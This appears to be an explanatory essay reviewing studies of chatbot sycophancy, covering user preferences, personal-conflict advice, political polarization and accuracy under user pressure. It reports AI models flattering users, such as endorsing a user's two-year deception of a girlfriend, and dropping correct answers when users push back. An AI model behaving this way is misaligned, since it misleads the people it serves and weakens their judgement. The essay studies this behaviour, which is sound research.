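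Designers of a chatbot that disagrees with users also have to decide which kind of warmth to keep. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations with chatbots and rate them. The ratings separated three traits: enthusiasm for the conversation, excessive eagerness to please, and uncritical agreement. Readers associated enthusiasm with good qualities and eagerness to please with bad ones, while their view of uncritical agreement was mixed. So a chatbot could probably be lively and interested without grovelling. However, chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic, and Rehani and colleagues worry that users may want some of the behaviour that makes chatbots sycophantic.

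In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* shows that separating warmth from agreement can also be hard for developers. The study tested models on the same questions before and after training them to be warmer. Some versions of each question included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X". If a model answered correctly without that remark and wrongly with it, the remark caused the error. A company that wants a friendlier chatbot could run this test before and after the change to check whether the chatbot has become more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

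### Advice about other people

Far more people may ask chatbots about a quarrel with a friend than about gun control. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, when asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. A model replied that the pretence seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

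*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants read imagined disputes and an AI's response to them, and others discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*, puts the increase in willingness to use it again at 13 percent.

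The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which Iyer reports as a likely reason for the effect on judgement. In a quarrel, the missing counterevidence is the absent person's side of the story. A chatbot could bring it up without criticising anyone, for instance by asking what the girlfriend would say about those two years.

Participants judged the sycophantic and the more critical responses equally neutral, according to Schneier on Security. In the political experiments, by contrast, people saw disagreement as highly biased. Tone may explain the difference, since Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison chatbot as critical but polite. Or people may not expect a chatbot to have a side in a dispute about someone's girlfriend, whereas they have heard for years that AI companies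 favour one party. Either way, people preferred the flattering responses without recognising that they were flattering.

### Choosing after trying all three

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested preference directly by having 500 people each try three versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, all with the same instructions about tone. Each person described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a short conversation with each version. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one.

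That is well above the third expected by chance, but nearly half chose something else. The published test statistic implies that the other two versions got about 25 and 20 percent, so a substantial minority, at least one person in five, wanted to keep talking to the challenging version.

People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. So the sycophantic version seems to have been more popular because it was more comfortable to talk to, not because people thought it was a better adviser.

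The same paper reports one of the few experiments long enough to give some idea of whether people keep using a chatbot. For three weeks, people discussed personal topics with one of the three versions, in 12 sessions of at least seven turns each. The 1,364 participants included a group without a chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. Compared with users of the neutral version, they also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

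Yet they weren't noticeably more likely to stay. About 16 percent of people with a chatbot didn't complete all the sessions, and this share did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = .36). Participants were paid for their time and earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so the result doesn't show what unpaid users would do. It does suggest that three weeks of being challenged isn't unpleasant enough to make people give up money to avoid it.

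In this experiment, the sycophantic version left users less satisfied with their real-life social contact, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version. But agreement may also have benefits. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people who had first talked to an agreeing chatbot used more expressions of agreement when they later discussed the topic with another person.

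### Accuracy without approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. Naveed and Fain then tested whether people like a truthful chatbot when they use one.

Researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and ran it on standard tests. One test measured how often the model agreed with a user's stated opinions. Another measured how often it answered correctly when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

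| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement ("objective") | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Next, 200 people each used one version of the chatbot to discuss three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. A fourth version was mildly sycophantic. The objective chatbot had instructions to be respectful and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the version without instructions.

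Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual didn't detectably improve these ratings, but with only about 50 people per version, a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The versions also didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though people who talked to the objective chatbot were more likely to become less confident in their opinions.

In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than the ones ordered, and revised them after feedback from the chatbot. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions of the chatbot. People who dislike an objective chatbot may lose little by avoiding it for a task like this, where their draft is already adequate. The difference in accuracy would matter much more to someone asking whether two medicines are safe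 together.

Complaints from another experiment help explain why a challenging chatbot can seem disrespectful. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), one participant found it "strange they were questioning my decision not to vote", and another felt that the chatbot "was not doing what I asked it to do". The second complaint is about control and sounds like reactance. Others called the chatbot's manner "snarky" or "rude", which a designer can fix more easily. Typing "Change my mind" gives the chatbot permission to argue in a way that only mentioning a decision does not.

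### An ordinary chatbot that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on 30 kinds of decision is much more reassuring, since an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together despite its sycophancy. Participants completed ten tasks each, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money or estimating a tax bill. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or discussed the task for about three minutes with a chatbot that knew their leaning. The chatbot was built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

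Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the user's leaning and 38 percent opposed it. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

Hardly anyone expected this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

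A more sycophantic version, instructed to help people feel confident about their leaning, raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 percent but narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This suggests that flattery did influence people, but that something else in the ordinary chatbot, most likely the information, outweighed it. People who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on tasks with a right answer.

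People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less inclined to use it again, though this result is weak (p < .10). They knew that their choice would determine a later conversation for one participant in a hundred, so it had some chance of a real consequence.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies compared flattering chatbots with different things. If two camps' opinions started 100 points apart, Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest they would end up about 79 points apart after talking to an ordinary chatbot and 97 after talking to a flattering one. If a critical chatbot would bring them to 65, then both it and the flattering chatbot would narrow the gap. But an experiment that compared only these two would find a 32-point difference, and readers might conclude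 that flattery drives people apart.

In their research on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic responses with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to make amends, but the results suggest that the choice of comparison matters.

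It can't explain everything, since Rathje and colleagues had a control group and flattery still made opinions more extreme. The subject matter may account for that. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot has few new ones to offer, and validation from a seemingly neutral source may be the newest thing it provides. By contrast, few people have a practised opinion on how to split $3 with a stranger when the money might get lost, so almost any consideration is new to them, and their friends won't be disappointed if they change their mind.

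The studies also measured different outcomes. In the political experiments, people reported attitudes, which are easy to exaggerate after a pleasant chat. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved real money, which gives people a reason to use good information whether or not they like it. Nobody has used both kinds of measure on the same subject, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

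The degree of flattery probably explains most of the disagreement about what people like. People rated an objective chatbot below an ordinary one, and a very flattering chatbot no higher than an ordinary one, or lower. People chose the sycophantic version more than half the time when the alternatives were a challenging chatbot and a neutral one from which the researchers had removed any leftover validation. They couldn't choose an ordinary chatbot, which is already fairly agreeable. These results would make sense if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, most people want roughly as much agreement as current chatbots give them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average.

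If that is right, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more flattering, but they may lose some of their users' approval by making them less flattering. The loss should be smaller if they add missing arguments and keep the friendly tone. MIT researchers are testing chatbots tuned to several levels of sycophancy, according to MIT IDE. The results could show more precisely where approval begins to fall and whether decisions improve before it does.

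### Preferences without labels

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* concludes that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to prevent harm, and that prevention will depend mainly on changes to the models. This directly challenges designs that leave users in control, because if people choose flattery whenever they can, letting them override a balanced default will undo it.

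But their participants chose between "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C". They knew how each conversation had felt, but nobody had told them that one model would agree with almost anything. Their choices therefore show which style people enjoy rather than which they would choose if informed. Warning banners slightly reduced people's willingness to use a flattering chatbot again, so labels might well change some choices.

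A better test would describe the three styles before people chose, perhaps as "takes your side", "gives both sides" and "argues with you". It would run for several months, letting people switch at any time and not paying them to stay. It should also record what they asked about, because the same person may want sympathy after a bad day at work and counterarguments before signing a mortgage, and a single setting would serve them badly in one of those cases.
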